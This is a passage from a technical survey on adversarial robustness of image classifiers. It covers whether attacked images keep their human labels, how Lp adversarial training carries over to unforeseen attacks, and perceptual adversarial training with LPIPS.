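The study covered only the medium budgets. The high budgets are up to twice as large, and nobody has shown that people can still recognize the objects in those images. The study also left out Fog and Mix, the attacks most likely to hide or replace the object. Kaufmann and colleagues don't report which model the attacks targeted, which matters because attacks on robust models tend to confuse people more, as shown below.

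*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports a smaller test in which six people and several models sorted images covered with geometric masks into the same ten very different classes. The people stayed above 93% accuracy at every difficulty level, while some models deteriorated badly from the easiest level on. This supports the view that visible patterns can fool models without hiding the object, at least when the classes are easy to tell apart.

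### A contest with human judges instead of budgets

Brown and colleagues proposed a contest in which human judges, rather than a norm, decide whether an attack is fair. Defenders submit a classifier that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers receive the code and weights and may submit any picture, whether edited, generated or found. An attack succeeds if the model gives one class when every judge agrees that the picture clearly shows the other. A single success breaks the defence, and the first defence to survive 90 days would win half the prize money.

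The contest deals with ambiguity in three ways. Brown and colleagues kept a photograph in the dataset only if all the human labellers called it an obvious bird or an obvious bicycle. An attacker earns nothing for an image on which the judges disagree. And a model may abstain on any attack image without penalty, but it must correctly classify at least 80% of a private set of clean images so that it can't abstain on everything.

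Under these rules, nobody can blame a successful attack on a bad label, but the contest measures something different from UA2. A model that abstained on every snowy picture could win, though it would be of little use for driving in winter. The approach also depends on having two classes that people never confuse. ImageNet includes many similar dog breeds, so requiring judges to be unanimous would exclude a large share of those images before any attack began.

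### Do people agree on images from generators?

People can label some generated images very reliably. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) used a GAN to make 4,800 attack images of ten kinds of scene and two kinds of object. Three online workers labelled each image, and 99.2% of the majority votes matched the intended class. Workers mistook 74.7% of the generator's ordinary images for real photographs, and 70.8% of the images from the less convincing of the paper's two attacks, so the attacks added little visible damage to what the generator already caused. The labelling task was easier than ImageNet's, though, because it had only twelve classes.

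Diffusion-based attacks came later, and studies of them have mostly asked people whether an image looks altered. In *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023) present an attack whose changes they describe as hard for people to detect. *SCOOTER* (2025) tested this attack, two other diffusion-based attacks and three that alter colours. All six targeted a ResNet-50 trained against L∞ attacks, and 346 people each rated 50 real and 50 attacked images.

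None of the six attacks was imperceptible. The attack by Zhang and colleagues came closest, with an average rating of −0.52 against 0.59 for the real images, a gap more than five times the permitted 0.2. It also fooled the classifier on only 8% of images. The most successful attack, the recolouring method Natural Color Fool, fooled it on 92%, but people rated its images at −1.69. Using GPT-4o instead of human raters would have missed some of this, because it gave the images by Zhang and colleagues an average of 0.50, which means it tended to take them for real.

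*SCOOTER* didn't ask people to name the object, so it did not test the first condition of its own definition. This matters most for the ACA attack, which produces entirely new pictures that only vaguely resemble the originals. The same doubt applies to *NatADiff* (2025), whose diffusion-based attack deliberately adds visual features of the wrong class. Adding more of these features brings the result closer to a blend of two classes.

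*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) tested label preservation more directly by having a clinician read X-rays that a diffusion-based attack had altered. The diagnosis stayed the same in 95.9% of cases, even though the attack had made the classifier worse than guessing. There still seems to be no comparable study in which people name the class of everyday photographs altered by a diffusion-based attack.

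Human labels are also informative when there is no original image to compare against. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) notes that earlier methods for probing classifiers often produced images that people couldn't recognise and labelled almost at random. It instead used a diffusion model trained on handwritten digits, which kept the images natural enough for people to read.

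Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used a GAN for the same reason. They took four robust ImageNet classifiers, all trained against L∞ changes of 4/255, and searched for GAN inputs that produced images on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed. For example, one might answer "lion" and the other "golden retriever". Sixty people then chose between the two classes, giving ten judgements for each of 1,008 images.

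On images made so that two classifiers give opposite answers, each of the four classifiers matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. Exactly one classifier in each pair agrees with any given person, so the average over the four has to be 50%, and scores near chance are not as bad as they sound. None of the four consistently agreed with people more than the others did.

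Reznik and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, testing 17 robust models that weren't used to make the images. These models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Resistance to small pixel changes had not given the models human-like boundaries between classes. But people disagreed often enough that many of the images would have failed the unanimity rule in Brown and colleagues' contest.

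### When a model ignores a real change

A classifier can also fail by giving the same answer after an attack has changed the image's true label. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues call such an image an invariance-based adversarial example in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018). An ordinary adversarial example changes the model's answer without changing the true label.

To produce such images, Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that turns an image into an equally long list of numbers and can run backwards to rebuild the image exactly. Some of these numbers are the class scores, which alone decide the network's answer. The researchers combined the class scores from one image with all the other numbers from a second, then ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 class probabilities as the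 first. A gradient-based version of the attack also worked on an ordinary ResNet-152. The researchers attribute these results to the usual training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using the rest.

However, such examples can be trivial when the size of the change is unlimited. If a model misreads some ordinary 8 as a 3, an attacker can replace any 3 with that 8, and the model will still answer 3. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, therefore look for changes to the true class within the pixel budget, where adversarial training teaches the model to keep its answer.

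Pixel distance can disagree with human judgement. For example, a handwritten 3 might be closer to the nearest image people would read as a 5 (distance 4) than to the same 3 moved slightly sideways (distance 6).

- With a budget of 3, training covers neither image, so the model may still misread the shifted 3.
- With a budget of 7, training covers both. It teaches the model to answer "3" for the shifted digit, which is right, and also for the 5, which is wrong.
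- With a budget of 5, the model has both problems. It may misread the shifted 3, and it has learned to call the 5 a 3.

No perturbation budget works for this digit. A different distance measure would solve the problem only if it placed every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. With such a measure, you could classify every image correctly by labeling one example per class and giving each new image the label of the nearest example. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that finding this measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Their proof applies to any measure of similarity, not just Lp norms.

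They tested the argument on MNIST, a dataset of small handwritten digits. For each of 100 digits, a program searched slightly rotated and shifted training digits of other classes for a similar one, then used it to alter the original within an L∞ budget. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits. An edit counted as a success if at least 70% of them agreed on a new class.

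| L∞ budget | Method | Edits that changed people's label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| 0.4 | By hand | 88% |

Some of the program's edits at 0.3 changed the label people gave the image. On those images, an undefended network agreed with the new label 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at that budget never did. Both figures come from a few dozen images at most, but other robust models also agreed with people less often than the undefended network did, and models trained with larger budgets did worse still. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) had reported the same pattern a year earlier.

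One of the tested models was mathematically proven to be at least 87% accurate under any L∞ change of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 edits at that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-made edits, agreement with people fell to 12%. The proof is still correct, but it guarantees that the model keeps the original label, which was no longer right for many of these images.

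*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies very large changes that do not alter a model's answer. It leaves open whether training against small changes also helps with such large ones.

### How many L∞ attacks also fool people?

MNIST budgets are unusually large. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) examined whether labels also change at a budget used for colour photographs, the standard L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The paper's best model classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test images correctly under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked images it misclassified and rated their confidence as high or low.

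The researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did with high confidence. By this test, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most labellers made the same mistake as the model, because the attack had drawn something that looked like another class. The other invalid images showed nothing clear. If people would have labelled perfectly the 7,371 images they were not shown, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. That is close to the limit of about 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues had predicted for ever larger models and datasets.

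| Images counted | Best model | Estimated human average |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 73.71% | 90.46% |
| Without the 727 invalid images | 79.49% | 96.46% |

So invalid images account for part of the model's apparent weakness, but it still scores 17 points below people. The human figures are rough, since they come from only three colleagues, whose scores imply that they misread more than a tenth of the same pictures even before the attack. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and some were probably hard to recognise from the start. The figures also don't show how people would do against an attack aimed at them, since AutoAttack targeted the network.

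The corrected score of 79.49% has a further problem, because the team checked only the images that the model got wrong. If an attack had turned a deer into a horse and the model still answered "deer", the benchmark would count the answer as correct, and the team's check would miss the mistake. Tramèr and colleagues found this same failure on MNIST.

### Would a tighter budget solve the problem?

A small enough budget would prevent any allowed change from altering the true label, and even a modest reduction helps. On MNIST, lowering the budget from 0.4 to 0.3 cut the success rate of hand-made edits from 88% to 26%. ImageNet budgets also look fairly safe by this standard. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using an L2 change of 19, while Singh and colleagues test at an L2 budget of 2. They also cite a cat that looked like a patterned shower curtain after an L∞ change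 of 16/255, four times the usual 4/255.

A 2023 study by Gaziv and colleagues, cited by Bartoldson and colleagues, found that small L2 changes misled people even on high-resolution ImageNet photographs. People were easier to fool when the attack had targeted a robust network. Meaningless noise can fool a fragile network, but a robust one may change its answer only when the picture starts to resemble another class. As models become more robust, attacks within the same perturbation budget may therefore start to change an image's true label.

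A single budget also applies to very different pictures. Erasing a bird takes a much smaller L2 change when the bird is small in a wide landscape than when it fills the frame. A budget small enough to prevent erasing the small bird excludes many harmless changes to the picture of the large one.

On MNIST, even models trained with L∞ budgets below 0.1 were more likely than an undefended network to miss a real change of digit. Tramèr and colleagues made models agree with people more often by adding small rotations and shifts to the training attack, but models trained this way with large budgets still did worse than the undefended network. A benchmark with a tighter budget has more trustworthy labels but tests fewer of the changes a real attacker could make.

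## How much does training against Lp attacks protect against other attacks?

Networks trained against Lp attacks resist most unforeseen attacks better than undefended networks do, but much less well than they resist the attack they trained on. Three large studies from 2019 to 2023 measured this gap.

### One network, eight training attacks (2019)

Kang et al. (2019) trained 48 networks on ImageNet-100, each against one of eight attacks at one budget. All were ResNet-50s, so differences in their scores come from the training attack, not the architecture. They used 10 attack steps in training (30 for the elastic attack) and 200 in testing. During training, the attack's strength was drawn at random between zero and the budget.

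The table gives each network's mUAR, its average score over the six test attacks. L∞ budgets are in brightness levels, and L2 budgets are on the usual 0-to-1 scale.

| Training attack | Budget | Clean accuracy (%) | UAR against L∞ | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞ | 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| L∞ | 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞ | 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L∞ | 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
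| L∞ | 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2 | 0.6 | 86.6 | 38.0 | 27.1 |
| L2 | 2.4 | 84.7 | 61.9 | 40.0 |
| L2 | 4.7 | 82.3 | 72.9 | 46.8 |
| L2 | 9.4 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L2 | 18.8 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 50.5 |

With L∞ training, mUAR peaks at a budget of 4 and then falls to 31.8, while robustness to L∞ attacks keeps rising until a budget of 16. A developer who tested only against L∞ attacks would pick one of the two largest budgets and get a network that is less robust to other attacks. Kang and colleagues think these networks fit L∞ noise too closely. Lower clean accuracy can't fully explain the drop in mUAR, because the L2-trained network with only 68.3% clean accuracy still has an mUAR of 50.5.

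The best mUAR, 50.7, means that L2 training gives on average about half the robustness of training on each attack directly. L2 training substantially improved scores on five of the six attacks, all but fog, including elastic, snow and Gabor, which look nothing like L2 noise.

Adding a second training attack hardly helped. Kang and colleagues trained on whichever of the L∞ and L2 attacks caused the higher loss on each image, which doubled the computation and raised the best mUAR from 50.7 to 50.9. Adding L∞ attacks to training on strong elastic attacks cut the network's UAR against elastic attacks from 91 to 43. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) also reports that training against elastic attacks transfers poorly to other attacks and sometimes makes a network more vulnerable to them.

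### The same test on all of ImageNet (2023)

Kaufmann and colleagues repeated the comparison with all 1,000 ImageNet classes and the eight core attacks of UA2. A standard ResNet-50 has 76.1% clean accuracy and a UA2 of 1.6%. Training against L∞ changes of up to 8/255 raises UA2 to 10.0% but lowers clean accuracy to 54.5%. Training against L2 changes of up to 5 raises UA2 to 13.9%, which means the network still misclassifies about six of every seven attacked images, and lowers clean accuracy to 56.1%.

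| Attack (medium strength) | Standard | L∞-trained | L2-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 0.0 | 6.9 | 39.7 |
| Elastic | 4.4 | 11.8 | 11.9 |
| Wood | 6.3 | 23.9 | 19.4 |
| Glitch | 0.4 | 14.4 | 12.2 |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Pixel | 0.3 | 5.2 | 9.7 |
| Snow | 0.1 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| Gabor | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| **UA2** | **1.6** | **10.0** | **13.9** |

Training against Lp attacks protects much better against some other attacks than others. Both trained networks gain about 15 points of accuracy against snow and at least 11 against glitch, but almost nothing against kaleidoscope or Gabor. An attacker free to pick any attack would use one of those last two. Union accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under every attack, is at most 0.7% for the L∞-trained network and 0.3% for the L2-trained one.

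Training with a smaller perturbation budget reduces clean accuracy less but also protects less. At an L2 budget of 3, clean accuracy is 62.8% and UA2 is 12.2%. Raising the budget from 3 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by almost seven points and raises UA2 by less than two.

### 706 models and six unseen attacks

Each of those studies used one training recipe and at most a few dozen networks. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) covers 706 models trained with many different methods. Of these, 396 were trained on CIFAR-10 against L∞ changes of 8/255, 239 on CIFAR-10 against L2 changes of 0.5, and 56 on ImageNet against L∞ changes of 4/255. The other 15 were built to resist non-Lp attacks or corruptions. In total, 187 of the models came from earlier publications, and the team trained the rest.

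Each model faced six attacks that were not used to train the Lp models. Two are Lp attacks, one with the training norm at a larger budget and one with a different norm. For a CIFAR-10 model trained on L∞ changes of 8/255, these are L∞ at 12/255 and L2 at 0.5. The other four are ReColorAdv, StAdv, and two attacks called PPGD and LPA, which are bounded by LPIPS. (The benchmark also measures robustness on new kinds of photographs, which is a separate matter.)

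Accuracy averaged over the six attacks was lower than accuracy under the training attack by 18 points for the L∞-trained CIFAR-10 models, 42 for the L2-trained ones and 22 for the ImageNet models. These averages include both easy and hard attacks. An ordinary L∞-trained ResNet-18 with 83.4% clean accuracy scored 49.4% under its training attack and 45.5% under the two unseen Lp attacks, but only 19.1% under the four non-Lp attacks. That is still some protection, since CARD-Deck, a leading defence against random corruptions that doesn't use adversarial training, scored 0.0% on the same four.

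An L∞ change of 8/255 to every value in a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of about 1.7, more than three times the budget of 0.5 that the L2 models trained on. Those models also started from a higher accuracy, because that budget is fairly easy to resist. The 42-point drop therefore doesn't mean that L2 training generalises worse.

Models that were more robust to the training attack were also more robust to unseen attacks, but by a smaller margin. The top L∞-trained CIFAR-10 model scored 70.7% under its training attack and averaged 35.8% under the unseen ones, while a model ranked 111th scored 43.3% and 24.8%. The top model therefore led by 27 points on the training attack and 11 points on the others.

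One model did much better than expected from this pattern. It was trained with hypersphere embedding, which places a network's final features and class weights on the surface of a sphere. Its accuracy was 53.8% under the training attack, which ranked only 70th, and 46.2% under the unseen attacks. It ranked third when Li and colleagues averaged robustness to unseen attacks and to new kinds of photographs. A network with the same architecture and ordinary PGD training had nearly the same accuracy under the training attack, 53.5%, but only 27.8% under the unseen attacks.

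Li and colleagues don't explain this result, and it needs checking. They compared their Lp attack with AutoAttack and found an average difference of 0.16 points, but for the non-Lp attacks they relied on settings from earlier work. A method that changes the scale of a network's outputs can weaken an attack without making the network more robust, as Croce and Hein showed for PGD. Some of the 18-point lead may therefore come from attacks that missed existing errors.

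The benchmark also forecasts unseen robustness by assuming that it rises linearly with seen robustness. Under that assumption, a model with perfect robustness to its training attack would average 52% under unseen attacks for L∞ training on CIFAR-10, 35% for L2 training on CIFAR-10, and 52% for ImageNet. These forecasts are better read as a description of how slowly unseen robustness has been rising than as ceilings. The best L2-trained model in the benchmark already scores 36.65%, above the 35% forecast for L2 training.

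There seems to be no newer study of comparable size on how well Lp training protects against optimised non-Lp attacks. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares design choices by how well they protect against perturbations unseen in training, but its adversarial tests are all L1, L2 and L∞ attacks. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reviews attempts to defend one model against diverse threats and describes the gains as limited. It finds that redesigned training objectives improve only marginally on ordinary adversarial training.

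### Why there is any carryover

Training against one attack can protect against another partly because the two can produce similar images. An L2 change of 2, spread evenly over an ImageNet picture, moves each value by about 1.3 brightness levels. That is well within an L∞ budget of four levels, so L∞ training covers many possible L2 changes. An L1 change of 75, spread evenly, moves each value by only 0.13 levels and does little harm. An effective L1 attack therefore concentrates its changes on a few pixels and exceeds the L∞ budget there. This fits the results of Singh and colleagues, whose L∞-trained ConvNeXt resisted L2 attacks much better than L1 attacks.

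Overlap between attacks can even make robustness to unseen ones provable. According to *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Croce and Hein showed that certified robustness to L1 and L∞ attacks implies certified robustness to attacks in every other Lp norm. But overlap can't explain the gains against snow or glitch attacks, which change some pixels by far more than any of these budgets allow.

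A more general reason is that adversarial training makes the loss less sensitive to changes in the image. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For small changes the loss is roughly linear, and the most an attacker can add to it is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} g\cdot\delta = \epsilon\,\|g\|_1, \qquad \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} g\cdot\delta = \epsilon\,\|g\|_2$$

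Training that keeps the worst-case loss low therefore tends to shrink g. Non-Lp attacks also depend on g. When PGD adjusts snowflakes or warps, it follows the gradient Jᵀg, by the chain rule, where J records how much each setting changes each pixel's value. In the earlier snowflake example, extra brightness raised the loss at a rate of 2. If training halves every entry of g, that rate falls to 1, even if the training included no snow.

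This argument holds only for changes small enough for the linear approximation. Kaleidoscope's polygons change the image far too much for that, so a smaller gradient at the original photograph is little help in predicting how the network will respond to them. The explanation is plausible, but the three studies don't test it because they didn't measure gradients alongside how much protection carries over to other attacks.

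### Why the protection is partial

A network can also learn a defense that works only against its training attack. Tramèr and Boneh found this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in which most pixels are black. The first-layer filters of their L∞-trained network learned to ignore any value below a threshold. An L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.3 can't raise a black pixel far enough to activate these filters, but an L2 attacker with a budget of 2 can turn four black pixels completely white. Under L2 attacks the network's accuracy was 11.3%, barely above the 8.5% of an undefended network.

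PGD would have missed this weakness because the filters have zero gradient below the threshold. The network looked robust to L1 and L2 attacks until Tramèr and Boneh used gradient-free attacks. UA2 relies on plain PGD, so it could overstate robustness for the same reason.

Sometimes no amount of training can give full protection, because a classifier that resists one attack must be vulnerable to another. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for a simple two-class problem. Each example has one strong feature, which usually equals the label (+1 or −1), and many weak features, each mostly random noise but slightly correlated with the label.

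Suppose there are 10,000 weak features with an average of 0.02 for positive examples and −0.02 for negative ones, and a standard deviation of 1. Their sum averages 200 for positive examples, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label about 98% of the time. The two attacks affect these features in opposite ways:

- An L∞ attack with a budget of 0.04 shifts every weak feature from an average of 0.02 to −0.02, which reverses their sum. It barely moves the strong feature.
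- An L1 attack with a budget of 2 can turn the strong feature from +1 to −1. Spending the same budget on the weak features would change their sum by only 2 out of 200.

After the L∞ attack, a positive example has a strong feature that points to "positive" and weak features that point to "negative". A negative example after the L1 attack has exactly the same distribution, so no classifier can tell the two apart. Any classifier's average error over the two attacks is therefore at least 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

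Tramèr and Boneh prove that a similar conflict exists between L∞ noise and small rotations or shifts, which can hide the strong feature among the weak ones. In this case, the lower bound on average error is slightly below 50%, and it approaches 50% as the attacker can move the feature to more positions.

They caution that real images are much more complicated than this. Their CIFAR-10 experiments show a mild conflict between resisting L∞ attacks and resisting L1 attacks. A network trained against L∞ changes of 4/255 had 71.0% accuracy under that attack and about 19% under L1 attacks. A network trained against L1 attacks had 66.2% accuracy under them. Without any conflict, one network could reach a union accuracy (the share of images it classifies correctly under both attacks) of at most 66.2%. Training on the stronger of the two attacks for each image gave 61.1%.

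The conflict therefore lowers accuracy by about five points, while the L∞-trained network is about 47 points less accurate than the L1-trained one under L1 attacks. Most of that gap comes from the network never having trained on L1 attacks rather than from a fundamental conflict. The same is true of rotations and shifts. The L∞-trained network had about 9% accuracy under them, compared with 5.9% for an undefended network, but training on L∞ attacks together with rotations and shifts gave a union accuracy of 65.7%, about five points below the ceiling of 71.0%.

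The jointly trained networks reached 100% accuracy on their training data. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks may have memorised examples because they couldn't find features that resist both attacks. Training against other attacks can also give little protection against Lp attacks. Li and colleagues found that a network trained on StAdv's warps had 0.1% accuracy under L∞ attack.

### Is L2 training really better than L∞ training?

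Kang, Kaufmann and their colleagues recommend L2 training as the baseline for unforeseen attacks. L2 training has the higher score in both ImageNet comparisons above and on CIFAR-10, where Kaufmann and colleagues report a UA2 of 45.8% for L2 and 41.5% for L∞ training. But the advantage is narrower than these averages suggest.

On ImageNet, the advantage of L2 training over L∞ training comes entirely from JPEG. Without that attack, the L2-trained ResNet-50 averages 10.2% and the L∞-trained one 10.4%. In the 2019 results, the two kinds of training are about equal at small budgets. The L∞-trained network with 83.9% clean accuracy has an mUAR of 42.3, and interpolating between the L2-trained networks on either side of that accuracy gives the same value. L2 training does better only at larger budgets, where L∞ training stops helping. L1 and JPEG, two of the six attacks in mUAR, may also favour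 L2 training for the reasons below.

More training data can also remove L2's lead. With a set of generated images about 1,000 times as large as CIFAR-10, L2 training gave a UA2 of 51.2% and L∞ training 51.5%. *OODRobustBench* also includes pairs of CIFAR-10 models trained with the same method and architecture but different norms. Under unseen attacks, the larger pair averaged 36.65% (L2) and 35.8% (L∞), and the smaller pair 35.0% (L2) and 35.2% (L∞). Only four of the six attacks are identical for the two norms, so these comparisons are approximate, but they don't suggest a general advantage for L2.

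It is unclear why L2 training does better in some cases, but one possible reason is that an L2 budget permits large changes in a few places. With a budget of 9.4, an attacker can turn 88 values from black to full brightness, whereas an L∞ budget of 16 levels allows only faint changes. L2 training may therefore prepare a network better for attacks that strongly alter small areas.

L∞ training may protect poorly against JPEG attacks because of how JPEG transforms an image. Apart from its rounding and scaling steps, the transform is close to a rotation of the list of pixel values, which preserves L2 length but not L∞ size. An L2 ball around an image therefore keeps its shape when the image is written as wave patterns, but an L∞ ball doesn't, and some wave patterns with small L2 length fall outside it. L∞ training doesn't always fail against JPEG, though. The L∞-trained ViT-B described earlier,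 with a training budget of 4/255, scored 52.6% on it. The ResNet-50's poor result may be partly due to its larger budget of 8/255.

### Does a better Lp score predict better protection?

Two of the studies seem to contradict each other. Kaufmann and colleagues report that UA2 correlates with Lp robustness among adversarially trained models, while Li and colleagues conclude that Lp robustness correlates poorly with non-Lp robustness. Li and colleagues measure this with R², the share of the variation in accuracy under an unseen attack that a linear fit on robustness to the training attack explains. For L∞-trained CIFAR-10 models, R² was close to zero for StAdv and LPA.

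Some of the disagreement comes from which attacks were measured and whether their results were averaged. Li and colleagues calculated R² for one attack at a time, and the results varied widely. Robustness to ReColorAdv correlated well with Lp robustness, and for Lp attacks with a different norm or budget, R² was above 0.7 in every setting. A model's unusual weakness to one attack has less influence on an average such as UA2. UA2 also includes JPEG, an attack that at least some Lp training protects against strongly.

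The correlation depends just as much on which models are included. In *OODRobustBench*, removing weaker models lowered the correlation for ReColorAdv among L∞-trained CIFAR-10 models. Among L2-trained models, removing the weaker ones raised the correlation for most attacks, because the team's own models and the published models followed different linear trends. The correlation over all models can therefore be weak even if robustness to other attacks rises steadily with Lp robustness within each group.

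The two findings seem compatible, judging by the individual scores that Li and colleagues publish. For the 20 ImageNet models they list, robustness to the training attack and average accuracy under the six unseen attacks have an R² of about 0.8. For the 20 CIFAR-10 models in their main comparison, R² is only about 0.25, but it rises to about 0.8 without two models that used unusual methods and did exceptionally well under unseen attacks. One of these two is the hypersphere model. All of these figures are higher because two of the six unseen attacks are Lp attacks.

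Lp robustness is therefore a reasonable guide to average robustness among similar models trained in similar ways, but a poor guide to how well a model will resist a particular attack, such as warping, or to how models trained by very different methods compare.

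## Does training against a perceptual distance close the gap?

A network trained against one kind of pixel change often remains vulnerable to other kinds of change, such as warping. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) proposed training against every change that a person would not notice. Let d*(x, x̃) be how different an image x and its changed version x̃ look to people, and suppose people can't tell them apart when d*(x, x̃) ≤ ε*. The ideal training attack could then use any x̃ within that limit.

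Nobody can compute d*, so Laidlaw and colleagues replace it with LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), an estimate based on a neural network's internal activations. Their neural perceptual threat model is the set of images within a given LPIPS distance of the original, and perceptual adversarial training (PAT) trains a classifier against attacks from this set.

PAT deliberately targets only changes that people miss. A bright sticker on a stop sign doesn't count because people can see it, even though it leaves the true label unchanged. Most attacks in ImageNet-UA are also visible, so any protection PAT gives against heavy snow or coloured polygons carries over from training on changes people don't notice.

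### How LPIPS measures a difference

Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced LPIPS in 2018. It passes both images through a convolutional network and compares the activations inside. Layer l produces a grid of w_l × h_l positions, with a list of numbers (one per channel) at each. LPIPS scales every such list to length 1, which gives ĝ_l(x), then divides by the square root of the grid's size and joins the layers into one long list φ(x):

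$$\phi(x) = \left(\frac{\hat g_1(x)}{\sqrt{w_1 h_1}}, \ldots, \frac{\hat g_L(x)}{\sqrt{w_L h_L}}\right), \qquad d(x_1,x_2) = \|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2$$

Suppose a position has two channels, with values (3, 4) for one image and (4, 3) for the other. Both lists have length 5, so scaling them to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and the squared difference is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. Dividing by the square root of the grid's size makes each layer contribute the average of these squared differences to the squared distance, so a fine grid doesn't outweigh a coarse one. If every position in five layers differed by 0.08, the squared distance would be 0.4 and the LPIPS distance 0.63.

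The original LPIPS also gives each channel a weight learned from human judgements. Laidlaw and colleagues leave these weights out because LPIPS works well without them. For testing, they use the first five layers of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, usually with a budget of 0.5. The largest possible distance with these layers is √10, or about 3.2.

### Searching inside an LPIPS budget

An attack now has to raise the classifier's loss while keeping d(x, x̃) ≤ ε. Laidlaw and colleagues use the margin loss, the highest output for any wrong class minus the output for the true class, so the network is wrong when the loss is positive.

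Perceptual PGD (PPGD) follows the same two-part routine as ordinary PGD, but both parts are harder. Under an L2 budget, the best small step follows the gradient. Under LPIPS, the attack also has to account for how much each pixel affects the distance. Let J be the matrix that records how φ responds to small pixel changes, and let g be the gradient of the margin. The attack looks for the step δ that maximises g·δ while keeping ‖Jδ‖₂ at or below the step size η. The solution is

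$$\delta^{*} = \eta\,\frac{(J^{\top}J)^{-1} g}{\|(J^{+})^{\top} g\|_2}$$

where J⁺ is the pseudoinverse of J. For example, take two pixels with equal gradients, where LPIPS is three times as sensitive to the second. JᵀJ then has 1 and 9 on its diagonal, so the step changes the first pixel nine times as much as the second. Real images have far too many pixels for anyone to invert this matrix, so PPGD approximates the answer with five rounds of the conjugate gradient method. It then returns any image that has left the budget, again approximately.

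The Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA) replaces the hard limit with a penalty during the search:

$$\max_{\tilde x}\; \mathcal{L}(f(\tilde x),y) - \lambda \max\left(0,\; d(x,\tilde x)-\epsilon\right)$$

The penalty is zero inside the budget and grows steadily outside it. LPA starts with λ = 0.01 and takes gradient steps. If the image is then outside the budget, LPA multiplies λ by ten and searches again, for up to five rounds. If the image is still outside at the end, LPA applies the same kind of projection as PPGD.

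This is too slow to repeat at every training step. Fast-LPA runs a single search, during which it raises λ from 1 to 10, and skips the projection. Some of its images therefore exceed the budget, which is acceptable for training but not for testing. With ten steps, it needs 21 forward and 11 backward passes, compared with ten of each for PGD.

### Do people notice what LPIPS measures?

Laidlaw and colleagues showed online workers pairs of images, usually an ImageNet-100 photograph and an attacked copy. Each image appeared for one second, with a quarter-second blank in between, and the worker then said whether the two were the same or different. They collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. They tested PPGD, LPA and five other attacks (L∞, L2, JPEG, StAdv's warps and ReColorAdv's colour changes), each at three strengths. When the two images were identical, workers answered "different"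 4.1% of the time.

AlexNet's average LPIPS distance for an attack correlated at 0.94 with the share of "different" answers. A ResNet-50 did almost as well, and even untrained networks with random weights beat L2 distance. But the correlation was computed over at most 21 averages, one for each attack and strength, so it is weak evidence of how well LPIPS predicts what people notice in a single picture.

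The changes to some of these images are also easier to notice than "imperceptible" suggests. At medium strength, people answered "different" for 9% of PPGD pairs and 11% to 17% of L∞, L2, JPEG and StAdv pairs, but for 27% of LPA pairs and 42% of ReColorAdv pairs. PPGD and LPA had the same LPIPS budget of 0.5, though PPGD may have used less of it.

### Whose activations set the limit?

PAT uses the adversarial training objective of Mądry and colleagues, with the LPIPS budget in place of the Lp budget. Laidlaw and colleagues tried two versions:

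- Externally bounded PAT measures LPIPS with a separate network, in this case AlexNet, whose weights stay fixed.
- Self-bounded PAT measures LPIPS with the classifier it is training, so the distance changes as the weights change.

Both versions attack only the training images that the network already classifies correctly. This saves time and keeps clean accuracy higher, but it reduces robustness somewhat. When Laidlaw and colleagues attacked every image in self-bounded training on CIFAR-10, union accuracy rose from 21.9% to 26.8% and clean accuracy fell from 82.4% to 74.5%.

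The argument for using LPIPS instead of an Lp norm is that LPIPS gives similar distances to attacks that people find similarly visible. The L2 and L∞ sizes of the same attacks vary widely, so an Lp budget that covered them all would be too large to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues also found that LPA fooled a network on nearly all the images where L2 or StAdv attacks succeeded, while the sets of images fooled by those two attacks overlapped only partly.

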